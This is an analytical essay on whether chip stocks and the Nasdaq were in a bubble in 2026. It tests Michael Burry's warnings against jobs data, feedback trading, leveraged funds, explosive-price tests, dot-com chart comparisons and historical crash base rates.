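Four weeks later, investors were much more worried about higher interest rates. On June 5 the government reported 172,000 new jobs for May against a forecast of 85,000, and the main stock indexes fell, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall St slides as chip stocks fall* (2026). The yield on ten-year government bonds rose 5.5 basis points to 4.532% (Fortune, 2026). Oil prices had pushed yields up earlier in the year, but they fell that day, so the jobs report is the most likely cause of the rise in yields.

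The fall in stocks is harder to explain. Chip makers were already losing momentum after a steep climb, and Meta fell 5.5% on a report that it might sell new shares to pay for AI infrastructure. CTV News reported that about as many S&P 500 stocks rose as fell. Higher rates would explain some of this pattern, because they hurt fast-growing technology companies more than most, but so would bad news about AI.

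In early August, employment figures were unexpectedly weak. Bond yields fell, and by mid-afternoon the S&P 500 was up 0.6% and the Nasdaq 1.2%. CME Group attributed the rise mainly to relief that the Federal Reserve might not raise rates, although good company results and hopes of progress on the war also helped. Chip stocks were among the best performers.

A year earlier, stocks had still risen on good jobs news. The S&P 500 gained 1% on June 6, 2025, after a better-than-expected report, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 6/6/2025* (2025). Each of these days had other news, and a handful of cases could match the theory by luck. But bond yields moved as one would expect in both June and August 2026, and stocks moved in the opposite direction both times, which suggests that stocks were still responding to economic data.

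Consumer sentiment data support Burry's claim better. The final index for May was 44.8, according to the University of Michigan (2026), 3.4 points below the preliminary figure, which was already a record low. The S&P 500 rose 0.4% on May 22, the day of the release. Two years earlier, on May 10, 2024, a discouraging sentiment report cut into the market's gains, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 5/10/2024* (2024). But the 2024 report suggested that households expected more inflation, which bears directly on interest rates. In the May 8, 2026 report, households' inflation forecast for the next year had fallen slightly, to 4.5%.

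### Data-center orders and household mood

Even if chip stocks did not respond to consumer sentiment at all, that would not show they were overpriced, because the profits of companies such as Micron and Nvidia depend far more on data-center orders than on how families feel about petrol prices. This argument is weaker for chip makers that sell more to phone, computer and car makers, since they are more exposed to consumers, but it is strong for the stocks at the center of the AI rally.

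Consumer sentiment is also an unreliable guide to consumer spending. On May 22, the day of the record-low sentiment reading, strong results from the discount retailer Ross Stores helped lift the market, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 5/22/2026* (2026). Reuters' *What's good for the US economy now may not be good* (2026) reported that consumer spending was still strong at the end of June. In July, Gupta (2026) argued in *Top Market Takeaways*, a J.P. Morgan private bank newsletter, that stocks and sentiment could diverge "without necessarily signaling trouble". The bank earns money when its clients invest, but the spending figures support the argument.

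The objection is weaker for the S&P 500, which is meant to represent companies across the economy. If technology shares alone can push it to a record while most of its members fall, someone who buys the index for a broad stake in American business is relying heavily on AI. That increases their losses if investors are wrong about AI, though it doesn't mean the index is overpriced.

The rest of the economy may not offer much protection either. In the June Reuters article, Guy LeBas of the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott described corporate investment as the biggest swing factor in economic growth, pointing to the largest technology companies' plans to spend $700 billion or more. Good economic data in 2026 therefore partly reflected the AI boom. If those companies cut their spending, economic growth would slow just as chip makers' profits fell, and the earlier good data would have been little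 help in predicting it.

The November selloff shows this dependence. Strong jobs figures and high inflation had led traders to put the odds of a December rate increase at 92%. In *November Nightmare on Wall Street*, Mazzola (2026) listed rate fears and doubts about how companies would finance the AI build-out among the causes of the decline. On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and its technology sector fell more than 7%. Technology made up a third of the index but accounted for more than 60% of that day's loss. Bond yields also fell sharply, whereas new fears about rates would have pushed them up, so doubts about AI probably did more than economic data to cause the fall that day.

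## Whether prices were rising because they had been rising

Burry's second premise was that stocks were rising simply because they had been rising. Some of the buying in spring 2026 followed automatically from earlier gains, especially at funds that multiply the daily moves of chip stocks. That buying probably amplified the rally without causing most of it. Statistical tests detected self-feeding growth in several chip stocks, including Micron, but mostly not in the Nasdaq as a whole. These tests can't show whether prices were too high.

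### Bubbles and their near relatives

In any bubble, as in the dot-com years, prices rise well above what expected profits can justify. The economist Joseph Stiglitz added a cause. In his formulation, which Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, adopt as the core intuition, the price is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow. They split the price into two parts:

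price = fundamental value + bubble component

Investors who know that a share is overpriced will still hold it if they expect the bubble component to grow fast enough. Suppose they require a return of 8% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the component will vanish. In the years when it survives, it has to grow by 35%, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. A bubble of this kind can't level off, because investors would then have no reason to hold the share.

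Momentum is the tendency of rising prices to keep rising for a time, and it doesn't show whether a stock is overpriced or underpriced. An underpriced stock can have momentum if investors are slow to take in good news. In a boom that profits justify, price and fundamental value rise together. Higher profit forecasts accounted for most of the SOX's gain between the end of 2025 and May 8. A market can also be overpriced without rising. If analysts overestimate a company's profits for years, its shares may stay at $150 when they are worth $100, even though nobody expects to sell them for more.

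The last case matters for Burry's argument because he also claimed that Wall Street was overstating profits. If he was right about that, chip stocks were too expensive whether or not past gains were driving further gains.

### Fama's objection

Some economists doubt that "bubble" is a useful word. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". The decline must be predictable in advance, because anyone can look back and find prices that rose and then fell.

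Eugene Fama defended this view in a 2016 Chicago Booth Review discussion with the behavioural economist Richard Thaler. Thaler proposed that a bubble exists when prices exceed a rational valuation, and Fama asked how anyone would test that. Thaler conceded that clean tests exist only where the value of the assets is visible. His example was an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned nothing in Cuba and usually traded at $85 to $90 for every $100 of its assets. When President Obama announced better relations with Cuba, the price jumped to about $170, although the assets were worth no more than before. Fama called this an anecdote. Chip companies can't be checked this way, because most of what a buyer of Micron shares pays for is profit the company has yet to earn.

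Fama also pointed out that the market kept rising after the warnings of "irrational exuberance" in the 1990s. He said it never fell back to its level at the time, but the S&P 500 did fall below its December 1996 level in early 2009. Even so, an investor who sold in December 1996 would have waited more than 12 years for a lower price and missed the dividends.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's claim on US industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years. They agreed with him that such rises do not predict unusually low returns on average, but found that they make a crash much more likely. They also found that investors can do better by looking beyond the price rise, because crashes were more likely when companies were issuing many new shares, when prices had become more volatile, and when the newest companies had risen most.

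Others have tried to identify the AI bubble while it was happening. Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, uses a checklist of four signs, one of which concerns share issuance. In January 2026 his verdict was "not yet". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that by November Lamont saw all four signs and put the chance of a bubble at 70%. Economists in Cambridge and London scored 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that their index gave a 97% probability of an AI bubble as of September. The index gave 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. These forecasts partly meet Fama's demand because the economists published them before knowing the outcome. An obvious weakness of the press index is that it measures what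 journalists write, and by September they had spent months writing about warnings like Burry's.

Burry's posts only partly meet the demand. He predicted a reversal, but he allowed for up to another year of gains and gave no level at which he would admit he was wrong. Fama's view of momentum largely supports him. Fama told Thaler that momentum gave him "the biggest problems of all", because it looks as if markets are failing to absorb information and he could not explain it as a reward for risk.

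### How buying can follow from earlier gains

The 1990 paper *Speculative Dynamics and the Role of Feedback Traders* describes feedback traders as people who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, instead of trading on expected fundamentals. Economists had usually assumed that better-informed speculators would stabilise such a market by selling whatever became overpriced.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, showed how rational speculators could destabilize prices. If speculators know that a rise will attract feedback traders, who buy because prices have risen, they can profit by buying early, and their buying causes the rise that attracts those traders.

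A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Speculators learn on Monday that a company will announce good news on Tuesday worth $10 a share. On Tuesday, feedback traders buy in proportion to Monday's rise. All other investors sell in proportion to the gap between the price and the true value. Suppose that feedback traders buy half as many shares for each dollar of past rise as the others sell for each dollar of overpricing. Speculators bid Monday's price up to the level they expect on Tuesday, so the rise is the same on both days, and the market balances when:

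0.5 × rise = rise − $10

rise = $20

The share rises by twice what the news is worth and later falls back by $10. Without the speculators, it wouldn't have risen on Monday, the feedback traders would have had nothing to chase, and Tuesday's rise would have been $10. More generally, if k is the strength of the feedback:

total rise = rise due to news / (1 − k)

Feedback doubles the effect of news when k is 0.5 but adds only a ninth when k is 0.1. Read literally, Burry's sentence implies that k is close to 1, so prices can keep rising with hardly any news.

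The result depends on how De Long and colleagues set up their market. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) re-examines the model. One step in its argument is that someone has to sell to the feedback traders, and rational traders do so by selling short. When economists allow for more trading dates, they find that the overshooting is usually weak or absent and speculators most likely steady the price. The model shows that rising prices can cause further rises, but it can't show how much of the 2026 rally happened this way.

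### Leveraged funds

Some buyers follow a formula, which makes their effect easier to estimate. A leveraged fund aims for a multiple of an index's daily return. SOXL, for example, targets three times the daily return of the index SOXX tracks. To keep the multiple constant, the fund has to buy after every rise and sell after every fall.

Take a fund with three times leverage and $10 billion of assets. It needs $30 billion of exposure to chip stocks, which it gets mostly through contracts with banks. If the stocks rise 5%:

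- The exposure grows by 5%, to $31.5 billion.
- The fund gains $1.5 billion, so its assets grow to $11.5 billion.
- Three times $11.5 billion is $34.5 billion, so the fund has to add $3 billion of exposure.

The banks on the other side of the contracts usually buy the shares to protect themselves, so the order reaches the stock market, mostly near the end of the day. For any fund:

purchase = assets × L × (L − 1) × return

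The factor L × (L − 1), where L is the fund's leverage, is 6 for a fund with three times leverage and 2 for a fund with two times. Funds that bet against chip stocks also buy after a rise, because the rise shrinks their assets and leaves their bets too large. For a fund that promises three times the opposite of the daily return, L is −3 and the factor is 12.

Leveraged chip funds had become very large by May. One of them, SOXL, held $13.6 billion in December 2025, according to Smith (2025), in *SOXL’s $13.6 Billion Fund Faces Rebalancing Drag*. Its price then rose 378% between the start of 2026 and May 26, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *$10,000 in SOXL Became $131,000 in 13 Months* (2026) reports. The combined assets of all US leveraged chip funds peaked in June, then fell by $63 billion to $100 billion, the lowest since late April, according to *美国杠杆半导体ETF资产规模从峰值暴跌630亿美元，创4月以来最大回撤* from the Chinese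 financial news site 华尔街见闻. The peak was therefore about $163 billion, nearly triple the total in the last week of March, so assets must have been a little under $60 billion then and more than $100 billion by May 8.

These figures allow a rough estimate for May 8, when the SOX rose about 5.5%. With $100 billion of assets, the funds had to buy about $11 billion of chip stocks if they all used 2x leverage, and $33 billion if they all used 3x. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) put the combined market value of Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML and Micron at about $8.9 trillion in March. The purchases were 0.1% to 0.4% of that. Even if buying 1% of a company's shares raised their price by 5%, a generous assumption, the funds added only 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the day's rise, which corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.35. The funds' assets were probably above $100 billion by then,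 but the companies were also worth more than in March.

Investors can strengthen or cancel this effect by adding or withdrawing money. If they withdraw $1 billion from the $10 billion fund after its 5% day, the exposure it needs falls by $3 billion, which cancels the $3 billion it would otherwise have added. In 2026 at least some investors added money instead. *MUU Becomes the Fourth Single-Stock ETF to Cross $5 Billion* (sumit, 2026) reported that MUU, a fund offering twice the daily return of Micron, grew from $516 million at the start of the year to $5.4 billion in late May. New money made up $1.3 billion of the growth, and gains made up the rest. Individuals are the main customers of such funds, so the new money is also a small sign of their appetite for chip stocks that spring, though it doesn't show how much they bought directly.

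Daily rebalancing compounds the same fund's gains when the stock rises steadily. Micron's shares had gained 230% for the year and MUU had gained 712%, far more than twice as much, because the fund increased its bet after each day's gain. A similar fund for AMD gained more than 52% in the week of Burry's warning, according to ETFdb.

The formula works in both directions, so leveraged funds also deepen falls. Hindustan Times' *Why leverage turned the AI chip sell-off into a market rout* (2026) blamed them, along with margin calls, for magnifying the losses in July. A margin call is a demand that someone who borrowed to buy shares put up more money or sell. But new buyers can offset the forced selling. When the Nasdaq-100 dropped in October, investors put $6.1 billion into the triple-leveraged chip fund in one week, according to 황's *나스닥100 급락에 반도체 3배 레버리지 61억달러 '저가 매수'* (2026). At three times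 leverage, that money would have bought about $18 billion of exposure.

### Option dealers and trend-following funds

Options can produce the same kind of buying. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable when the share price rises. Dealers who sell calls want to earn a fee without betting on the share, so they hedge by holding some of the shares. The number they need depends on the option's delta, which is how much the option's price changes when the share price moves by $1.

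Suppose a dealer sells one-month calls on a million shares at a strike of $110 while the share trades at $100. For a stock as volatile as many chip stocks were that spring, the delta is about 0.32, so the dealer buys 320,000 shares. If the share rises to $105, investors are more likely to use the calls and the delta rises to about 0.43. The dealer then needs 430,000 shares and buys another 110,000, however expensive the company has become. If the share doesn't reach $110 before the calls expire, the dealer sells all the shares it bought as a hedge.

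Puts can have this effect too. A dealer who sells a put hedges by selling shares short. As the price rises, the put becomes less likely to pay out, so the dealer buys some of the shares back. Whoever sold Burry his puts on SOXX may therefore have added slightly to the rally.

Whether dealers' hedging speeds up or slows a rally depends on who sold the options. Many investors sell calls on shares they already own to earn extra income. If dealers buy those calls, they hedge by selling shares as the price rises, which slows the rally. Total trading volume doesn't show which effect was larger in May, because it combines the options dealers bought with those they sold, and dealers don't publish their positions. Burry said puts had become expensive, but large daily swings in chip stocks could explain that without any rush of buyers.

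Trend-following funds buy assets whose prices have risen over the past weeks or months and sell those that have fallen. A simple rule is to buy when the price is above its average over the past 50 or 100 days and sell when it is below. As the SOX climbed from its March low, it would have risen above such averages, and funds following that rule would have switched from selling to buying. Once they held a full position, though, a further rise would give them no reason to buy more.

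Trend followers also tend to reduce their positions when prices swing more widely. A $1 billion fund that aims for yearly swings of 10% can hold $250 million of an index that swings by 40%, but only about $170 million of one that swings by 58%. The SOX's daily moves in the week to May 8 correspond to a yearly rate of about 58%. Trend followers may therefore have helped push prices up in April, then sold during the rally in May, when Burry was writing.

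### Tests for explosive prices

Economists have a statistical test that comes close to Burry's claim. Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published it in 2011, and Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu extended it in 2015. It fits this equation to past prices:

price now = constant + δ × previous price + effect of recent changes + random shock

If δ is 1, the level of the price doesn't help to predict its next move. If δ is above 1, each rise makes the next expected rise larger, and economists call the price explosive. The term for recent changes accounts for ordinary momentum, so a run of rises isn't enough to make a price explosive. Researchers often use the logarithm of the price, in which case the price counts as explosive only if its percentage gains are increasing.

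To find when a bubble began, researchers fit the equation to the early part of the data, then refit it as they add later prices. They date the start of the bubble to when the evidence for a δ above 1 passes a threshold, and the end to when it drops back below. The 2015 version also varies the starting point of the data, because an earlier boom and crash can otherwise hide a later one.

Sarkar and Wells modified the 2011 test to allow for changes in volatility. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, modified the 2015 test to allow for the value of new technology. The four versions give very different dates for the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq Composite:

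| Version of the test | Explosive growth in the Nasdaq |
|---|---|
| Phillips, Wu and Yu | June 1995 to September 2000 |
| Sarkar and Wells | April 1995 to September 2000 |
| Phillips, Shi and Yu, applied by Chen and colleagues | May 1996, then November 1999 to March 2000 |
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology | December 1999 to March 2000 |

The early dates would have been little help in deciding when to sell. The Nasdaq rose about fivefold between June 1995 and its peak in March 2000, and even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002 it was higher than in June 1995. The later dates are more useful, but the evidence for them is weaker. In Chen and colleagues' adjusted test, the statistic was 1.952, just above 1.918, the most lenient of the usual thresholds, and the signal disappeared when they estimated the adjustment over slightly different years.

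For AI stocks, the result depends on how the test treats volatility. When prices start to swing more widely, the standard test can wrongly classify large random moves as explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells found that it flagged 11 of 12 large AI-related companies in 2022–2026. For 2018–2020, before the AI boom, it flagged 10 of the 11 they could test. Their version flagged six in the later period: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. They found explosive episodes still under way at Alphabet, at TSMC since September 2025 and at Micron since October 2025. Micron's was the strongest, and Micron was the only one of the 12 companies whose entire 95% range of estimates for δ lay above 1. Their test would still flag a stock with no explosive growth about one time in ten, so one of the six could easily be a false alarm.

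Neither Sarkar and Wells, who studied 2020–2026, nor Chen and colleagues, who studied 2020–2025, found explosive growth in the Nasdaq as a whole. An earlier paper by Basele, Phillips and Shi found it in both the index and the biggest technology companies, so the choice of data and method matters here too. If the two newer papers are right, the self-feeding growth was confined to a few companies, which fits Burry's focus on parabolic stocks better than his forecast for the whole Nasdaq-100.

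None of this research settles what happened in the six weeks before Burry's warning. Chen and colleagues' data stop in December 2025, and Sarkar and Wells finished their paper on May 12, probably with data from before most of the rally. The SOX didn't accelerate steadily over those weeks. After jumping on March 31, it rose about 1.7% a day until April 23, about 1% a day until May 1, and about 2.1% a day in the week to May 8. Only the final week looks parabolic, and that is far too short a period to test.

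### Explosive prices and value

Even a reliable signal would only describe how a price grew. The test doesn't use information about profits, so it can't distinguish a bubble from a company whose prospects are improving faster and faster. Sarkar and Wells, for example, date Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024 and link both its start and its end to the company's profit reports. They call the end a collapse, but the shares reached a high of $147 that November and stood at about $215 in May 2026.

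Chen and colleagues show why a new technology can cause false alarms. Suppose that AI will add $100 to a company's value in five years, and that investors value each dollar at 97 cents for every year they have to wait. The gain is worth about $86 today and $89 next year, so it grows by about 3% a year because it is getting closer. Under the same assumptions, a bubble also has to grow by about 3% a year for investors to keep holding it. In simulated markets with a technology boom and no bubble, the standard test detected explosive prices in 93% of cases, when it should have done so in 5%. The rate rose to 100% when the researchers used the ratio of prices to dividends.

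Chen and colleagues estimate how much of the Nasdaq's level technology can explain, using patents, productivity and investment in information technology, and test only the remainder for a bubble. For 2020–2025 they again found no sign of one in the index, although some signals remained for Tesla and Apple. But the adjustment assumes that companies invest in technology for good reasons. Based on data from 2006–2019, it treats a 10% rise in such investment as justifying a Nasdaq about 23% higher. They acknowledge that if share prices encourage companies to build too many data centers, the method counts part of the bubble as genuine value. Burry's complaint about AI was that companies were building too much, so the finding rebuts him only if the spending turns out to be sound.

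## Price charts of 2026 and of 1999–2000 compared

Burry's third premise was that stocks in 2026 were following the path they took in the months before March 2000. His charts correctly show that chip stocks were rising almost as fast as in early 2000, but they don't show that a peak was near. He later moved the supposed peak from June to October. The record of earlier industry booms is a better guide, and it suggests that in May 2026 chip stocks had at least an even chance of falling 40% or more within two years.

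### From October 1999 to October 2002

In mid-October 1999 the Nasdaq Composite stood just below 2,700. It first closed above 3,000 on November 3, above 4,000 on December 29, and above 5,000 on March 9, 2000. The next day it peaked at 88% above the October low. The SOX rose faster, from roughly 500 in early October to about 1,330 on March 10, and most of that gain came after New Year.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Compared with the peak |
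|---|---|---|
| October 19, 1999 | 2,688 | |
| December 31, 1999 | 4,069 | |
| January 6, 2000 | 3,727 | |
| March 10, 2000 | 5,049 | peak |
| March 15, 2000 | 4,583 | −9% |
| March 24, 2000 | 4,963 | −2% |
| April 14, 2000 | 3,321 | −34% |
| May 23, 2000 | 3,165 | −37% |
| July 17, 2000 | 4,275 | −15% |
| December 29, 2000 | 2,471 | −51% |
| October 9, 2002 | 1,114 | −78% |

The March 10 peak was hard to recognise at the time. The Nasdaq had already lost almost 10% in three days in early January and recovered, so the 9% drop in the three days after the peak looked familiar. Two weeks after the peak the index was back within 2% of it, and the Nasdaq-100 set its own closing high on March 27. In the week ending April 14, the Nasdaq Composite lost a quarter of its value. By mid-July it had rebounded 35% from its spring low, and Intel's shares didn't peak until the end of August.

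Most of the losses came later, over two years. Cisco's stock fell about 89% from peak to trough, according to Phillips's *The Scene of the Bloody Car Crash, Minutes Before It Happens* (2026). The SOX fell 84%, according to Dow Jones' *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite took 15 years to regain its closing high, and the SOX took about 18.

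### The chip-stock overlay

Burry published his main chart on May 6. It overlaid the SOX of 1996–2000 on the SOX since 2022, and he wrote that the "pattern and level is closer than numbers alone would suggest" (quoted in Jain, 2026, *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts*). He repeated the comparison in words on May 8, in the post that made headlines.

Both lines end with a steep climb after several uneven years, but the match depends heavily on which points one lines up. The SOX hit a major low in October 1998, 17 months before its peak. It hit major lows again in October 2022 and April 2025. If October 2022 corresponds to October 1998, the peak should have come in March 2024, when the SOX was at less than half its May 2026 level. If April 2025 is the right match, the peak was due in September 2026, 30 months later than the first match implies.

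Taken literally, the chart also implied that chip stocks would rise further. The SOX gained about 99% in the two months before its peak on March 10, 2000. By May 8, 2026, it had gained about 65% from its low of March 30. A full repeat would have taken it from roughly 7,100 to about 14,100, or 20% above its close on the day of the warning. The last months of a bubble can be very profitable, which is one reason few shareholders sell during them.

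### The ten best performers

The BTIG analysis of the Nasdaq-100's ten best performers, with its average gains of 784% in 2026 and 622% before the peak of March 2000, was the work of Jonathan Krinsky, the firm's chief market technician. Burry shared the data on X on May 6, according to JBizNews' *Michael Burry Compares Today’s ‘More Extreme’ Nasdaq Surge To Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). Krinsky's figure for calendar 1999 was 559%. (IBTimes UK's *Today's Tech Stock Rally More 'Extreme' Than the Dot-com Bubble* (2026) has "1996" instead of 1999, which must be a slip.)

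Krinsky chose these ten stocks only by their past gains. Dow Jones lists them as Sandisk, Western Digital, Seagate, Micron, Intel, Lam Research, AMD, Warner Bros. Discovery, Marvell and Applied Materials. Nvidia isn't on the list. Nine of the ten companies make chips, chip-making equipment or data storage, and Warner Bros. Discovery makes films and television. Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns Nvidia's AI demand may be temporary* (2026) instead describes the ten as the "top 10 AI stocks".

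The average also depends heavily on one company. Sandisk had risen 3,960%, so it supplied about half of the total:

average of the other nine = (10 × 784% − 3,960%) / 9 = 431%

The median gain of the ten leading stocks was 354% in 2026, lower than the 455% of 2000, according to GMT8 Press' *Comparison between 2000 and 2026* (2026). The median is less sensitive than the average to one extreme winner. The comparison with calendar 1999 supports Burry's warning more. Qualcomm rose about 2,620% that year, but the other nine stocks rose about 330% on average, well below the 2026 average of 431%.

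The gains of ten winners picked with hindsight are a poor measure of what investors in the index earned. Seagate and Western Digital joined the Nasdaq-100 only in December 2025, so a fund that followed the index missed much of their rise. The same may be true of the 2000 group. The market as a whole, measured by the Nasdaq Composite, gained about 110% in the year to March 10, 2000, and about 46% in the year to May 8, 2026.

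Krinsky drew a milder conclusion from the numbers than Burry did. He thought the companies' businesses were "clearly better today" and didn't expect anything like the 84% collapse, but warned that the SOX could fall 25% to 30%. He also thought May 6 had "all the makings of a swing high", meaning a temporary peak, though he admitted he had recently been too cautious about chip stocks. By June 2, however, the SOX was almost a fifth higher.

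### The two months to June 2

On June 2 Burry compared the previous two months with the two months before March 10, 2000. Suresh (2026), in *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu*, reports the figures:

| | Two months to March 10, 2000 | Two months to June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 37.3% | 33.4% |
| SOX | 99% | 92% |

Price charts are the closest match between the two periods, and the resemblance is strong for chip stocks. Indexes very rarely come close to doubling in two months. But both of the windows compared seem to start at a low, which exaggerates the similarity of the gains.

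QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, lost 9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stocktwits, and by June 2 it was up just over 21% for the year. The 33.4% gain fits between those two figures almost exactly:

0.91 × 1.334 = 1.21

Burry's window must have started within a day or so of the end of March, when stocks were near their lowest point of the year. About 30% of the Nasdaq-100's gain only made up for the earlier loss.

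The window for 2000 probably starts at a low too. The Nasdaq Composite gained 25% in the two months from January 10 to March 10, but 35% from its low on January 6. The Nasdaq-100's 37.3% gain is much closer to the second figure. Starting two trading days earlier adds about ten percentage points to the Composite's gain, more than twice the gap between the Nasdaq-100's gains in 2000 and 2026.

Rises of this size have also marked the start of long rallies. The Nasdaq Composite gained 37% in the two months from its low of March 9, 2009, and 36% in the two months from March 23, 2020. Over the following year, it rose another 30% and 44%, respectively. Neither case closely matches 2026, because both rallies followed severe crashes, whereas the 2026 rally followed a mild decline and carried the index to records. But an investor can't tell from a two-month gain of a third alone whether a long rally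 is starting or nearing its end.

### Why such charts look convincing

Anyone who draws an overlay makes several choices after seeing the data. One is the scale. The SOX stood at about 1,330 at its peak in 2000 and about 11,770 on May 8, 2026, so the two lines need either separate axes or a common starting value. With separate axes, the plotted height of the old line is:

height = a + b × old price

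The person drawing the chart can choose a and b so that the old line starts and ends at the same heights as the new one. A rise from 100 to 200 then looks as steep as a rise from 100 to 500. The lines can still differ between those endpoints, but readers tend to give those differences little weight.

A chart that circulated widely in February 2014 showed the Dow Jones Industrial Average since mid-2012 matching its path before the crash of October 1929. The market technician Tom McClellan published it and credited the parallel to another technician, Tom DeMark. The Dow had nearly doubled before the 1929 crash but had risen less than 40% since mid-2012, and plotting the two periods on separate axes hid this difference. The Dow did not crash, and it ended 2014 up 7.5%.

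Converting both lines to percentage gains from a common start makes their scales comparable, but it does not determine which dates to align. The 2000 line ends at a peak known in hindsight, while the 2026 line ends on the day Burry drew the chart. Aligning that day with March 10, 2000, assumes what the chart is supposed to prove. Burry could have drawn a similar chart a month earlier or later, and the peak would have appeared on that day instead.

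Burry's later posts illustrate the problem. *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that in November he matched the Nasdaq-100's October 6 high with the top of the dot-com bubble. If June 2 had corresponded to March 10, 2000, as in his June comparison, October 6 would have corresponded to July 14, 2000. By that date in 2000, the Nasdaq Composite had fallen by more than a third and recovered to about 16% below its peak, whereas the Nasdaq-100 was setting a new high on October 6, 2026. The November comparison may turn out to be right, but in that case the June one placed the top four months too early.

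Other similarities to the dot-com bubble pointed to more than a year of further gains. In MarketWatch's *Party Like It's 1999*, Krinsky noted that the Nasdaq-100 had closed above its 20-day average for 60 sessions in a row, the longest such run since one that ended in February 1999. After that earlier run ended, the Nasdaq Composite more than doubled before peaking over a year later.

In *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, Burry recalled that his most famous trade, the bet against mortgages, had come with "a fairly concrete timeline". Many of those loans had low introductory interest rates that expired on known dates, after which borrowers would struggle to pay. The comparison between the SOX in 2026 and in 2000 rests on resemblance, with no similar schedule to indicate when prices might fall.

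### What usually follows a doubling in price

A chart overlay compares the present with one boom, chosen because it ended in a crash. A fairer method is to take every boom of similar size and count how many ended in a crash. Greenwood and colleagues did this for US industries, using share returns from 1926 to 2014.

They defined a run-up as a two-year return of at least 100% that also beat the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump, they required a five-year return of at least 50%. Each industry needed at least ten companies. They recorded only the first month in which an industry qualified, then ignored that industry for two years to avoid counting the same boom more than once. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

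They found 40 run-ups, and 21 of them crashed. In an ordinary two-year period, the chance of a crash was 14%. The danger rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Minimum two-year return, both in total and above the market | Run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

These groups overlap, since an industry that gains 150% has also passed the lower thresholds. About 16 of the 21 run-ups in the 125% row crashed, so most of the crashes in the 100% row probably came from industries that went on to gain at least 125%. Of the 19 or so that passed 100% but never reached 125%, only about five crashed.

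In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices seldom fell immediately. They first rose another 30% on average, over about six months. Computer hardware stocks qualified in March 1999, then gained 113% over 17 months. Electronic equipment stocks, which include chip makers, qualified in December 1999, rose another 31% in three months and then fell 75%.

The delay before a crash matters a great deal to an investor who sells early and is judged after a year. The industry lost 41% in the first year in the nine cases where the crash began within three months, but gained 22% in the other 12. After two years, the losses were 49% and 37% respectively. Burry's allowance for up to another year of gains therefore reasonably describes how booms end.

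In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. This supports Burry's doubt that investors can wait for the top and then sell.

Forty cases are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the true rate after a doubling could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%, and they are not independent, because several industries boomed together in 1929 and again in 1999. However, run-ups in 31 other countries gave a similar result, with 53 of 107 ending in a crash.

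### The odds for chip stocks in May 2026

The SOX had gained 163.6% in the year to May 8, which might seem to put it in the most dangerous group. But it had fallen slightly in the year before that, and the rule also subtracts the market's return. In early May 2024 the SOX stood at about 4,700 and the S&P 500 at 5,188. The two-year calculation is:

SOX: 11,770 / 4,700 = 2.50, a gain of 150%

S&P 500: 7,399 / 5,188 = 1.43, a gain of 43%

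gain above the market = 150 − 43 = 107 percentage points

On the day of Burry's warning, the SOX had just passed the 100% threshold, and its five-year gain of 296% easily met the other condition. A week earlier, at about 10,600, it would not have qualified. The base rate for a crash was therefore about 53%, nearly four times the usual risk. Chip stocks then kept rising, and by early June their lead over the market was close to or above 125 percentage points. About three quarters of earlier run-ups that reached that level had ended in a crash.

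The SOX is an imperfect fit for the study. It has only 30 members, some of them foreign, while the electronic equipment category held 347 US companies in December 1999. A narrower index tends to swing more, so it can more easily pass the thresholds for both a run-up and a crash.

The SOX's run-up looked more dangerous than average. Greenwood and colleagues measured acceleration as the value of $1 after two years minus its value after one. The average was 1.23 for run-ups that crashed and 0.91 for those that did not. In the SOX, $1 had become about $0.95 after the first year and $2.50 after the second, which gives 1.55. Share prices across the market were also higher relative to past profits than in the average run-up that crashed.

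Fast sales growth, by contrast, offered little protection against a crash. Sales grew slightly faster in the US industries that crashed than in those that did not, but the difference was small enough to be chance. This weakens the common reply to Burry that chip makers in 2026, unlike many dot-com companies, had real and growing businesses. It doesn't refute that reply, because the researchers measured sales rather than profits, and chip makers had improved most in profits.

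An investor who sold in May would not necessarily come out far ahead, even if a crash followed. If the SOX rose another 30% after May 8, as in the average case, and then fell 40%, it would end at about 9,200, or 22% below its May 8 level. With a fall of 60%, the average for industries that crashed, it would end near 6,100, down 48%. If it rose 67% first, a 40% fall would only return it to its May 8 level. Across all 40 run-ups, including the 19 that did not crash, the average return over the next two years was 0%, so sellers on average missed no gain and could earn interest on their cash.

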